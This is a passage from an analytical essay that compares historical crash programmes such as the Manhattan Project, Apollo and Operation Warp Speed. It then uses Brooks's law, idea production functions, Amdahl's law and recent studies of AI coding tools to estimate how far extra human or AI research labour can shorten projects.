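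The CBO and CNA samples both leave out cancelled weapons such as DIVAD, so neither study could show whether concurrency sometimes causes a programme to be cancelled.

The studies also don't show how much time concurrency saves. Birchler and colleagues measured only cost, while Glass measured delay against a plan that concurrency may already have shortened. If a concurrent programme planned for six years and a sequential one planned for eight both overrun by 50%, they are equally late by Glass's measure, but the concurrent one finishes three years sooner. To give analysts a comparison, Glass suggested that Congress could ask the Pentagon to prepare a second, less concurrent plan for its most important programmes and update it as work went on.

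## Crash programmes that succeeded and crash programmes that failed

A crash programme accepts a much higher cost to finish earlier, often by trying several approaches at once and starting later stages before earlier ones are finished. The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Moon landings and Operation Warp Speed (the American effort to produce Covid-19 vaccines in 2020) all delivered a working result this way. The American cancer programme of 1971, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation of 1980 and Japan's Fifth Generation computer project missed their goals. These six are famous cases rather than a representative sample, so we can't estimate a success rate from them, but comparing them helps to show what a programme needs besides money.

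### The Manhattan Project

In December 1938 two chemists in Berlin found that uranium nuclei split when neutrons hit them. Physicists soon realised that each split also releases neutrons, which might split more nuclei in a chain reaction. Gosling (2010) reports in *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy, that by March 1940 researchers had shown that slow neutrons split uranium-235, a form that makes up one part in 140 of natural uranium. But a bomb would need a chain reaction with fast neutrons, and nobody could test whether one was possible without samples enriched in uranium-235, which did not yet exist.

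The U.S. government moved slowly at first. President Roosevelt set up a committee in October 1939, and its first grant, in February 1940, was $6,000. Two scientific reviews in mid-1941 found no assurance that the research would produce a useful weapon. Then a British group, the MAUD Committee, reported that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would make a bomb that existing aircraft could carry, and that the bomb could be ready in about two years. Roosevelt tentatively approved the project in January 1942 and gave final approval that December. The first test came 31 months later, in July 1945.

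Most of the work was in producing the explosive material. Uranium-235 is chemically identical to the common uranium-238 and almost as heavy, so engineers had to separate the two by exploiting a tiny difference in mass. They had four methods:

- In the electromagnetic method, a magnet bends a beam of charged uranium atoms, and the lighter ones curve more sharply into a separate collector. In 1940 a single machine would have needed 27,000 years to collect one gram.
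- In gaseous diffusion, a uranium gas passes through a porous barrier. Lighter molecules get through slightly more often, so the gas must pass through a long series of barriers.
- In a centrifuge, a spinning cylinder throws the heavier molecules outwards.
- In liquid thermal diffusion, a uranium compound fills the gap between a hot pipe and a cold one, and the lighter molecules gather near the hot wall and rise.

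The fifth route avoided separating uranium isotopes. In early 1941 chemists in California identified plutonium, and by May they had shown that it splits more readily than uranium-235. A reactor (then called a pile) could make it from ordinary uranium-238, and chemists could extract it.

In May 1942 the committee in charge could not pick a front-runner, Gosling explains, so it recommended developing the pile and three of the separation methods as fast as possible. The table shows that the early judgements were poor. The costs come from Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* and run to the end of 1945.

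| Route | Early judgement | Cost | Use in the first bombs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaseous diffusion | The MAUD Committee's choice | $512 million | Middle stage of uranium enrichment |
| Electromagnetic | MAUD rejected it | $478 million | Final stage of uranium enrichment |
| Thermal diffusion | British and American committees rejected it | $16 million | First stage of uranium enrichment |
| Plutonium | MAUD rejected it | $390 million | Fuel for the test device and the Nagasaki bomb |
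| Centrifuge | Early American favourite; MAUD rejected it | No separate figure | None |

A sponsor who had backed only the uranium enrichment method the British favoured would probably have had no bomb in 1945. The three uranium plants worked best in series, each feeding partly enriched material to the next. The plutonium route also nearly failed. In 1944 physicists found that reactor-made plutonium would go off too early in the simple gun-type bomb they had planned, so they switched to a harder design that a small team had been studying since 1943.

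Managers also took large risks by starting later steps before earlier ones were finished. In November 1942 they dropped the centrifuge and, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, decided to take the other three leading routes straight to full scale without pilot plants. (They did later build a small trial reactor for plutonium.) Crews started building the gaseous diffusion plant before engineers had a barrier that worked. Managers dropped the centrifuge because parts of the model kept failing from vibration, but work on it continued. Reed, in *Centrifugation and the Manhattan Project*, found that engineers had tested a full-scale prototype at close to production speed before managers abandoned it in early 1944. Centrifuges later became the standard way to enrich uranium, so the method was sound but not ready in time.

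Employment on the Manhattan Project peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944. Turnover was high, about 20% a month among construction crews at Hanford, the plutonium site, so roughly half a million people had worked on the project by the end of the war.

### What the AAA priority did

In 1943, money alone could not buy a motor or a machine tool because war factories had more orders than they could fill. The government rated every order, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, report that the Manhattan Project used the top rating, AAA, to prioritize its needs. It used AAA for individual purchases, but the project as a whole did not have that rating.

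The Manhattan District (1947), the Army organisation that ran the project, records in its own history that the project began in July 1942 with a priority rating of AA-3, the same as other war construction, partly because a higher one would have attracted attention. The rating rose to AA-2X in March 1943 and to AA-1 in July 1944. From September 1942, however, the project's officers could assign the higher AAA rating to any item they could not otherwise get in time. Early in 1943, for example, they raised a $5 million order for General Electric equipment to AAA, because 80% of the company's orders already carried AA-1 and an AA-3 order would have waited behind them.

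By March 1946 the officers had issued AAA certificates, which gave legal priority, for just over $77 million of goods, or about 4% of the project's cost. Although this share was small, the officers could use the certificates for items on the critical path.

The officers also found ways around shortages. Using copper for the electromagnets would have left less for artillery shells, so they borrowed about 14,700 tons of silver from the Treasury. In early 1944 the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos needed 70 machine tools, and manufacturers quoted delivery times of four to six months. The officers avoided that wait by taking existing tools from an aircraft factory on Long Island where the Navy was cancelling contracts. They stationed a man there to stop rival claimants taking the tools and had Army trucks waiting to collect them.

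### How far off the estimates were

The Manhattan Project went over budget like the projects in the reference classes above, but its sponsors kept paying. The Congressional Research Service cites an original estimate of about $148 million for 1942 to 1944, against a final cost of $2.2 billion. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime science, later gave Roosevelt a guess of $400 million, about a fifth of what the bomb cost.

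The schedule slipped much less, because the sponsors largely protected it by letting the cost grow. The British had expected a bomb by about mid-1943, and in March 1942 Bush thought 1944 was possible. The most accurate forecast, in the American review of May 1941, was that a bomb would certainly not be ready before 1945, which disappointed Bush.

Little of the Manhattan Project's money went to research. *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) reports that about 80% paid for producing the nuclear material and only 4% for Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Almost three-quarters of the total went to building and equipping plants rather than day-to-day operation. The project spent $27 million on heavy water plants in case graphite failed as a reactor material. Graphite worked, and the project made little use of the heavy water during the war.

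### Apollo

Apollo started with more of its technology already developed. When President Kennedy asked Congress in May 1961 to fund a Moon landing by the end of the decade, American rockets had already put satellites into orbit, engineers were developing the Saturn rockets and their largest engine, and an American had just made a 15-minute space flight. The physics had been understood for centuries, but nobody knew whether two spacecraft could meet and dock in orbit, or how people would cope with a week or more in space. Apollo 11 landed in July 1969, eight years and two months after Kennedy's speech.

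NASA pursued fewer complete approaches in parallel than the Manhattan Project had. Its engineers compared several ways to reach the Moon using paper studies, and in 1962 they chose to send a small lander down from a mother ship in lunar orbit. They then built hardware only for this plan. They saved time by working on different problems at once. Astronauts practised docking on the separate Gemini flights while contractors built the Apollo spacecraft, and robotic probes tested the lunar surface. Engineers also tested all three stages of the Saturn V rocket together on its first flight in 1967, instead of adding one stage at a time as was the earlier practice.

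Besides costing money, Apollo's speed contributed to a fire that killed three astronauts during a ground test in January 1967. No crew flew an Apollo spacecraft until 21 months later.

In 1962 Kennedy gave the Apollo programme a DX rating, the highest national priority for materials. At its peak the programme employed about 400,000 people, most of them at contractors. It cost $19.4 billion in total in the dollars of the time, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the largest item was the Saturn V at $6.4 billion.

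Berg and Ho, writing for the research organisation Epoch AI, put peak spending at 0.4% of GDP for the Manhattan Project and 0.8% for NASA under Apollo. A Congressional Research Service table gives the same figure for the Manhattan Project but dates the peak to 1946, after the war. The date is probably a slip, because the table also lists peak spending as 1% of federal outlays. That can equal 0.4% of GDP only when the government spends about 40% of GDP, as it did in the last year of the war. By fiscal year 1946, federal spending had fallen to about a quarter of GDP.

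Berg and Ho's figure of 0.8% of GDP is right for NASA as a whole in 1966, but it is double the share that went to Apollo, which received $3.0 billion, or 0.4%. The government's historical budget tables record NASA outlays of about $5.9 billion that year, or roughly 0.8%. The Congressional Research Service gives NASA's total funding as $4.5 billion, or only about 0.6%, but that total probably leaves out construction and administration.

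Chessen and Martell (2025), in *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence*, write that each programme cost about 0.4% of GDP annually. But Apollo averaged about $1.4 billion a year over 14 fiscal years, less than half its peak.

### Operation Warp Speed

The US government announced Operation Warp Speed on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first COVID-19 vaccine on 11 December, less than seven months later. Vaccines commonly take about ten years to develop, but most of the science behind the COVID-19 vaccines was already complete.

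The first two vaccines both used messenger RNA (mRNA), a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. The vaccine gets a person's cells to make a harmless piece of the virus, which trains the immune system. Researchers had been working towards this since about 1990. In 2005 Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman showed how to alter mRNA so that it caused less inflammation, and other teams spent years developing the fatty particles that carry it into cells. Outbreaks of two related coronaviruses, SARS in 2002 and MERS in 2012, had led researchers to study the spike protein on the surface of these viruses. By 2017 they knew how to hold it in the shape that produces the best immune response.

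Designing a Covid-19 vaccine was quick. Chinese scientists published the genome of the new virus around 10 January 2020, and Moderna and its government partners settled their design within days. Moderna's first volunteer received a dose on 16 March, two months before Operation Warp Speed existed. Almost all the remaining time went on testing and manufacture.

Warp Speed supported six vaccine candidates, two for each of three technologies, so a flaw in any one technology, such as mRNA, would have eliminated only two candidates. Two of the six never received American authorisation, and a third received it only in July 2022.

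The government also paid companies to manufacture doses before the trials had finished. This was a favourable form of concurrency because if a vaccine failed, the sponsor lost the doses and some factory time, but nobody injected the failed product. The companies still ran full trials, with about 30,000 people in Moderna's and 44,000 in Pfizer and BioNTech's.

Enrolling more people also made vaccine trials faster. A vaccine trial can produce a result once enough participants have caught the disease, and Moderna planned for 151 cases. Suppose 15,000 people receive a placebo and 1% of them fall ill every two months. The trial then gathers about 150 cases in two months, whereas one with 3,000 people on the placebo would need ten months. But the sponsor does not control the infection rate, and if the virus had been ten times rarer, even the large trial would have needed 20 months. American regulators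 also wanted a median of two months of safety data after the final dose, which more spending could not shorten.

Warp Speed's budget reached about $18 billion by the end of 2020, though totals vary depending on what they include. Even if all of it had been spent in one year, it would have been just under 0.1% of GDP. Officials secured supplies for vaccine makers using the Defense Production Act, which lets the government have its orders filled first. No workforce total is comparable with Apollo's, because companies that also had other business did most of the work.

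Warp Speed's contribution to the speed of development is debatable. The first authorised vaccine came from Pfizer and BioNTech, and Pfizer took no federal money for development. But the federal government had agreed to buy the first 100 million doses for $1.95 billion if the vaccine was authorised, so Pfizer knew it would have a buyer. Scaling up production went less well than development. The original aim was 300 million doses by January 2021, but companies had released about 64 million by the end of that month.

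### Three programmes that fell short

President Nixon signed the National Cancer Act in December 1971. Campaigners had compared the task to the Moon landings, and a congressional resolution had called for cancer to be conquered by 1976, the country's 200th anniversary. The National Cancer Institute's budget roughly tripled in four years to about $0.7 billion, or 0.04% of GDP. The institute's director could now send a budget request directly to the president, but the programme had no wartime powers over supplies. It funded many lines of research at once, including surgery, drugs, radiation and a search for viruses that cause cancer.

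The cancer programme lacked knowledge. Researchers did not yet know that many cancers begin with changes to a cell's own growth genes, which they started to discover in 1976. The biologist Sol Spiegelman compared an all-out effort to trying to land on the Moon without knowing Newton's laws. American cancer death rates, adjusted for age, kept rising until 1991 and have since fallen by about a third, thanks in large part to less smoking and earlier detection as well as better treatment. Wellerstein (2012), in *Do We Want Another Manhattan Project?*, argues that the programme did much good but revealed that cancer was a far bigger problem than many people had realised.

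The campaign against cancer also had much less money than the successful programmes. It received a tenth of Apollo's share of GDP, so one could argue that the country never tried a real crash programme. More money would surely have brought some discoveries forward, but nobody in 1971 could have listed what to build, the way the Manhattan Project's managers could in 1942.

Congress created the Synthetic Fuels Corporation in 1980, after two oil crises, to help companies make liquid fuel and gas from coal and oil shale. Chemists already knew how to make synthetic fuels. Germany had fuelled much of its air force with them in the Second World War, and South Africa had been making petrol from coal since the 1950s. The corporation's targets were the equivalent of 500,000 barrels of oil a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992, and Congress envisaged up to $88 billion of support in stages.

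The corporation could offer loan and price guarantees for several technologies, but producers still had to find buyers for the fuel. Oil cost about $35 a barrel in 1981 and less than $15 for part of 1986. The Congressional Research Service blames the programme's end in 1986 on lower energy prices, environmental problems, administrative difficulties and a lack of support from the Reagan administration. Demand for the fuel fell before political support did. By 1986 the corporation had backed only a handful of projects and most of the money was unspent. Stopping may well have been sensible, since the plants would have produced fuel that cost more than oil.

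In 1982, Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to develop computers that would reason with logical rules and eventually converse in ordinary language. At most about 100 researchers, on loan mainly from large electronics companies, worked at a central institute in Tokyo, and others worked in the companies' own laboratories. The project cost about ¥54 billion, or roughly $400 million. Annual spending was typically around 0.002% of Japan's GDP, which is small for a crash programme, though the project's goals were ambitious.

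The engineers built several experimental machines with many processors working in parallel, and these ran logic programs quickly. But the project had committed early to one general approach, logic programming, and nobody knew how to get from fast logical inference to understanding language. The project also lacked demand, because ordinary computers improved so quickly that customers had little reason to buy specialised ones. It did have patient political support. The ministry funded it for the full ten years and then paid for a short follow-up.

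### The six programmes side by side

| | Manhattan Project | Apollo | Warp Speed | Cancer programme | Synthetic Fuels Corporation | Fifth Generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known at the start | Fission; bomb possible in theory | Orbital rockets; short human space flight | Vaccine technologies; the spike protein | Some treatments; little about causes | Working processes | Logic programming |
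| Time | 2.6 years from final approval to test | 8.2 years to first landing | 7 months to first vaccine | Still running | Closed after 6 years | 10 years, then a follow-up |
| Total cost | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion | About $18 billion | Over $100 billion in four decades | Up to $88 billion planned, most unspent | About ¥54 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4% | 0.4% (all of NASA: 0.8%) | Under 0.1% | About 0.04% | Well under 0.1% | About 0.002% (Japan) |
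| Peak workforce | About 125,000 | About 400,000 | No comparable count | No single count | Small staff; private builders | About 100 at the central institute |
| Parallel routes | Five ways to make bomb material | One flight plan, with supporting programmes | Six vaccines, three technologies | Many lines of research | Several fuels and processes | Several machines, one approach |
| Legal priority | AA-3 rising to AA-1; AAA for single items | DX | Defense Production Act | Direct budget request to the president | None comparable | None comparable |
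| What was missing | Nothing decisive | Nothing decisive | Nothing decisive | Knowledge | Demand, then patience | Knowledge and demand |

Costs are not adjusted for inflation. All three successes had a government as the customer. The Congressional Research Service identifies this as a basic difference between energy research and the atomic bomb and Apollo programmes. A government can buy a bomb or a Moon landing even if nobody else would pay for it, but a new fuel has to compete with the old one. Warp Speed fits the pattern because the government bought the vaccine doses and gave them away.

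The successful programmes also had a clear test of success. A bomb test showed whether the design worked, and a vaccine trial measured how well the vaccine protected people. Energy research had to serve several aims that sometimes conflicted, including cheap fuel, a variety of sources and a cleaner environment. However, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation had a numerical target and still failed, so a clear goal was not enough without a buyer.

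### Would a "Manhattan Project for X" work for any X?

The historian Alex Wellerstein set up an alert for the phrase "Manhattan Project" and found that somebody called for a new one almost every day. In *We Don't Need Another Manhattan Project*, published by the Federation of American Scientists, he lists proposals for such projects on cancer, fusion power, cybersecurity and even nutritional supplements. People who make these proposals usually assume that if a government gathers the experts and gives them nearly unlimited money, they will find an answer in three to five years.

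Wellerstein's main objection is that the original Manhattan Project was a gamble at long odds, which looks like a sure thing only because it succeeded. The bomb was much harder to build than its sponsors expected when they approved it, and the war might have ended before it was ready. He also objects that people misremember it as a scientific project when most of the effort was engineering and construction. The science took about 4% of the money, so someone who wants a Manhattan Project for an unsolved scientific problem is asking for only that part, and there may be nothing to build with the other 96%.

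Wellerstein's remaining objections are political. The Manhattan Project took scarce resources from other war work, and secrecy kept Congress from examining it. It also became almost impossible to stop. Its sponsors had feared a German bomb, but when Germany turned out not to have a serious programme, the work went on and the target became Japan. These are reasons to hesitate before starting a similar project, but they also affect whether one could succeed. A public programme that ran to five times its estimate might be cancelled. Still, Apollo reached the Moon in public view, which suggests that secrecy is not essential. Wellerstein considers Apollo the more realistic model, and Chessen and Martell also prefer it for a national AI programme.

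Supporters of crash programmes can argue that the successes show how much ordinary delay is organisational, and the early history of the atomic bomb is good evidence for this. More than two years passed between Roosevelt's first committee and his tentative approval of the project in January 1942, and for much of that time a few university groups worked on small grants. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory where chemists identified plutonium, complained that the government was moving too slowly, and Vannevar Bush largely agreed.

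Only part of that time was wasted. Plutonium's usefulness became clear only in May 1941, so the government lost at most about eight months on that route before Roosevelt's approval, unless more money would have led to the discovery sooner. It probably lost more time on the uranium route, where the main obstacle was a lack of enriched samples, which money could have helped to make.

Other countries faced the same physics, so they offer a rough comparison. German scientists were not far behind in understanding, according to Wellerstein, but Germany never built an industrial programme and was nowhere near a bomb when the war ended. The Soviet Union did build a large one, with help from espionage, and tested a bomb in 1949. Once the principle was known, organisation and industrial effort made a difference of years.

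In 1984 the US health secretary said she hoped to have an HIV vaccine ready for testing in about two years. Governments have since spent billions of dollars on the search, and many of the same laboratories, companies and regulators later worked on Covid-19, but there is still no licensed HIV vaccine. The virus mutates quickly and hides inside immune cells, and almost nobody clears it naturally, so researchers have had no natural recovery to copy. A programme like Operation Warp Speed can shorten trials and start factories early, but HIV researchers have not had a vaccine that works well enough to need either.

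A sponsor who is unsure which kind of problem it faces can spend an amount between $6,000 and $2 billion to find out. In late 1939 Enrico Fermi, the physicist leading the chain reaction work, saw little likelihood of a bomb, and a government with $2 billion to spend would have had no design for a plant. A few million dollars for enriched samples and rival separation methods might have settled whether a bomb was feasible a year earlier. Construction, the expensive part, could then have begun as soon as there was a design.

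## How far more researchers, human or AI, can shorten a project

Doubling the number of researchers on a project rarely halves the time it takes, because newcomers need training, teams duplicate each other's work and everyone still has to wait for experiments. AI systems could supply far more research labour than hiring can, but they would remove only some of these limits.

### Adding people to a late project

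Frederick Brooks managed the development of a large IBM operating system in the 1960s. In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), he wrote that adding people to a late software project makes it later, a claim now known as Brooks's law. He admitted that this was an outrageous oversimplification, but he had good reasons for it. Newcomers have to learn the project from the people who would otherwise be doing the work. Some tasks can't be divided. A larger team also spends more time on coordination, because n people form n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so doubling a team from ten to twenty raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190.

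Brooks's law applies mainly to adding people late in a project. Suppose five engineers have four months of work left, and their manager adds five more. The newcomers produce nothing during training, which also takes up half of the original engineers' time. If training lasts two months, the team finishes in 3.5 months, a saving of only two weeks. If it lasts three months, the team finishes in 4.25 months, later than if nobody had joined. But if the original five had 20 months of work left, the enlarged team would finish in just over 12 months, even with three months of training. These figures leave out the time spent on coordination.

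AI systems avoid much of the training that new researchers need, because a company can run thousands of copies of a model that all start with the same knowledge of the project. The copies still have to coordinate, and they may all pursue the same idea. Scherer saw a similar problem in parallel teams that followed their director's preferences.

### Why twice the researchers make less than twice the progress

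Economists find diminishing returns across whole fields of research as well as within teams. They often describe them with an idea production function, an equation that relates progress to research effort. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, use this version:

growth rate of technology = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

S is research effort, measured as an effective number of researchers, A is the level of technology, and α is a constant. An exponent λ below one means that doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress. Economists call this "stepping on toes", because researchers who work at the same time often duplicate each other's results. The exponent β measures "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once researchers have found the easy ones.

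MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, a value they take from the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues. At that value, doubling the number of researchers multiplies the rate of progress by 2^0.75, or about 1.7. Research that would have taken ten years then takes 5.9 years and uses 19% more researcher-years. Finishing it in one year would take 21.5 times the original number of researchers.

The value of λ is uncertain because the two kinds of diminishing returns are hard to separate in historical data. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite evidence from Jones and Williams that λ is above 0.5. At 0.5, a tenfold speed-up would take 100 times as many researchers. They also cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that about half of the apparent stepping on toes comes from a fall in average ability as more people enter research. Adding copies of an AI model would not lower average ability, so λ could be closer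 to one for them, unless they duplicated each other's work more than people do.

Fishing out has been strong. Bloom and colleagues estimate that the effective number of researchers worldwide grew about 20-fold between 1930 and 2020, while technology improved at a roughly constant rate. This matters more for forecasting the whole economy than for a single project. A project with a fixed goal has to solve the same hard problems at any speed, so in this equation fishing out lengthens the project but doesn't change the proportion of time that extra researchers save.

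### A century of progress in a decade

MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research organisation Forethought, argue that AI could produce about a century of technological progress in a decade. They start from the growth of AI research labour. When they wrote in early 2025, the computing power used to train leading models was growing about 4.5-fold a year, and better algorithms were cutting the computing power needed for a given level of performance to about a third each year, a combined improvement of more than tenfold a year. The computing power available to run models was also growing 2.5-fold a year.

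If developers used all of this progress to run more copies of models at a fixed level of ability, the number of AI researchers would grow about 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows about 4% a year. Once AI labour equals all human research effort, it dominates the total within a year or two, even if its growth slows sharply. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI will probably reach that point within two decades, and perhaps much sooner.

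They then consider the ten years after AI labour has caught up. In their conservative scenario, a shortage of electricity has stopped training runs from growing. In their aggressive scenario, training runs can still grow, and AI systems also speed up improvements to their own algorithms.

| Growth per year | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power for training | None | 2-fold |
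| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computing power for running models | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research labour | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research labour over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

A century of progress in a decade requires ten times the usual rate. With λ at 0.75, research effort must first jump 21.5-fold. It must then grow by 40% a year, ten times its usual 4%, to make up for ideas becoming harder to find. Over the decade this comes to

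21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620

so the world would need about 620 times as much research effort at the end as at the start. Even the conservative scenario supplies far more, and MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that it would bring over 300 years' worth of progress.

That calculation treats research as pure thought, but research also needs equipment and physical labour. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for them by giving thought a weight of 0.7 and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, roughly matching the share of research spending that goes on wages. If the physical inputs don't grow at all, the required increase in thought rises from 620-fold to about 7,400-fold. They round their allowance up to 10,000-fold, still a thousandth of what the conservative scenario supplies. (Their text at this point gives the conservative increase as ten billion-fold, which would make the margin a million. Their own table gives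 ten million, and that figure agrees with fivefold growth for ten years.)

The model's weights matter less than its assumption that thinking can keep substituting for equipment. In the model, ten times as much thinking makes progress 3.3 times faster, however little laboratory equipment there is. This seems unlikely to hold after the first few tenfold increases. For example, a chemist with a million assistants and one furnace would soon run out of useful thinking for them to do.

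MacAskill and Moorhouse also describe a more pessimistic model, which they credit to the economist Philip Trammell. In this model, researchers first do the work that is easy to divide among them. Each further increase in their number then helps less, until almost all the remaining work has to wait for experiments that must be done one after another. A ten-million-fold increase in research effort raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the starting rate. That is enough to fit a century of technological progress into a decade, but the model leaves out "fishing out", the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that, with this effect included, it is no longer clear that progress would be that fast.

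They still think a century of progress in a decade is more likely than not, partly because progress is an average over many fields. Mathematics, computer science and fields that rely on simulation could advance enormously even if medicine made no progress. This is a reasonable defence of a claim about the whole economy, but it doesn't help the sponsor of a drug or a nanofactory, who needs one particular chain of steps to finish. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has forecast a similar speed-up for biology, where experiments are much harder to avoid than in mathematics.

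### The limit set by work that stays slow

The effect of faster thinking on a single project depends on how much of its critical path is thinking. Let f be the share of the critical path that AI speeds up, measured in time, and let s be the factor by which it does so. A project that used to take time T now spends (1 − f)T on the work that is no faster and fT/s on the work that is. Dividing the old duration by the new one gives

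speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

This formula is Amdahl's law, named after the computer designer Gene Amdahl, who argued in 1967 that extra processors do little for a program whose steps must run in order. If AI makes 60% of the critical path 100 times faster, the speed-up is 1 / (0.4 + 0.006), or about 2.5. A ten-year project would still take about four years, almost all of it spent on the 40% that AI did not speed up.

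| Share of critical path sped up | Twice as fast | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 60% | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

When a large part of the work stays slow, the first gains in AI speed bring most of the benefit. If AI does 60% of the critical path ten times faster, the whole project goes 2.2 times faster, and even a much better AI could not raise that above 2.5. To finish a project ten times sooner, AI must speed up at least 90% of the critical path.

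The share has to be of time on the critical path, which can differ greatly from the share of staff or budget. In the hypothetical 18-year project from earlier, thinking takes 9% of the time, so even infinitely fast thinking would make the project just 1.1 times as fast.

### Removing experiments

Amdahl's law assumes that the slow work remains the same, but better thinking can also reduce the amount of it. A team might choose more informative experiments, get more from old data or replace a test with a simulation. If r is the fraction of the slow work that remains, the formula becomes

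speed-up = 1 / (r(1 − f) + f/s)

If AI makes 60% of a project's work 100 times faster, the whole project goes about 2.5 times faster. If better planning also removes half of the remaining 40% by avoiding experiments, the speed-up rises to 4.9, and if it removes three-quarters, to 9.4. Once the thinking is fast, removing experiments shortens the project far more than speeding up the thinking further.

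MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if experiments became the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research labour to choosing and analysing them. They also expect sponsors to buy more equipment and run more experiments in parallel, at first with human technicians and later with robots. But parallel experiments can't replace design cycles that each build on the one before.

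AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins, shows how much laboratory work prediction can replace. Researchers have used it to predict more than 200 million structures. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that laboratory methods would have needed 80 years and 300 billion hours of work to match what it did in one year. That probably overstates the time saved, since nobody would have paid for most of those experiments. AlphaFold also predicts mainly a protein's final shape, while laboratory work can reveal other properties that drug developers need to know.

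AlphaFold learned from a large archive of protein structures that biologists had already worked out by experiment, but a team building a new kind of machine has no such archive.

### What AI has done for software

Software should be one of the easiest fields for AI to speed up, because the work is digital, tests are often quick, and a project may have few physical steps to wait for. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same calendar week a year earlier, then compared how their output changed. The data covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work alone on an assigned task.

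Developers who used all three generations of coding tools made 180% more commits (saved batches of changes), whereas autocomplete alone had raised commits by about 40%. The effect was smaller on measures closer to a finished product. Lines of code rose about 17-fold, but the number of projects that developers worked on rose by 50%, and the number of releases (packaged versions for users) rose by only 30%.

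Demirer and colleagues attribute the gap to stages that still need people, such as reviewing code and preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and the human effort that follows it, so one is a poor replacement for the other. If the two start out equally important at one stage of production, doubling the AI output alone raises the stage's output by about 21%, and an unlimited amount raises it by only 26%.

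The study was not a randomised experiment, and a developer may adopt a new tool just as a busy period starts, which would make the tool look more effective than it is. Demirer and colleagues tried to rule this out by matching on earlier activity and by running the same test on coding tools without AI. Their data also come mostly from public projects, so software that companies write for their own use is missing.

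Demirer and colleagues then looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen in most of them since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or users may need longer to find the good ones.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change that someone normally reviews before it joins the main code. Active developers averaged 21.2 merged pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

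Not all of that increase came from AI. He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adoption with that of coworkers in the same month, and their main estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Two other statistical methods, which compare adopters only with people who had not yet adopted, give about 1.14 and 1.18, and neither result is statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. The rollout was not random, and the company was unusually favourable for AI, with no limit on what its engineers could spend on the tools.

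Reviewers at the company soon became a bottleneck. The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold while the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer's load roughly doubled. The company coped mainly by relying less on human review and more on automated review. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, though this measure would miss many kinds of fault. A team can therefore relieve a human bottleneck by using AI for that step too, if it accepts less human checking.

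Adopting AI tools raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 but by only 12% in older ones, and the second figure could be due to chance. Earlier tools may even have slowed some people down. Demirer and colleagues cite a 2025 randomised trial in which Becker and colleagues found that experienced developers took 19% longer with AI.

### What AI companies report about themselves

AI companies use AI more heavily than most companies do, but almost all the figures on how much it helps them come from the companies themselves. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) collects several from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic reported that the lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. Its document on Claude Mythos Preview gives a self-reported productivity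 gain of about fourfold.

Anthropic makes a more modest claim about the overall pace of its research. In its August 2026 risk report, the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). An eightfold rise in code and a less than twofold rise in pace would fit what Demirer and colleagues found outside the company. Anthropic gives a similar explanation. It described human code review as its new constraint and cited Amdahl's law, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

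In September 2026 Anthropic published an R&D Automation Index, which measures how much of the company's AI research and development Claude does. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February. Leading means that Claude completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude either led or did large parts under close human direction in more than 90% of the work. It did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

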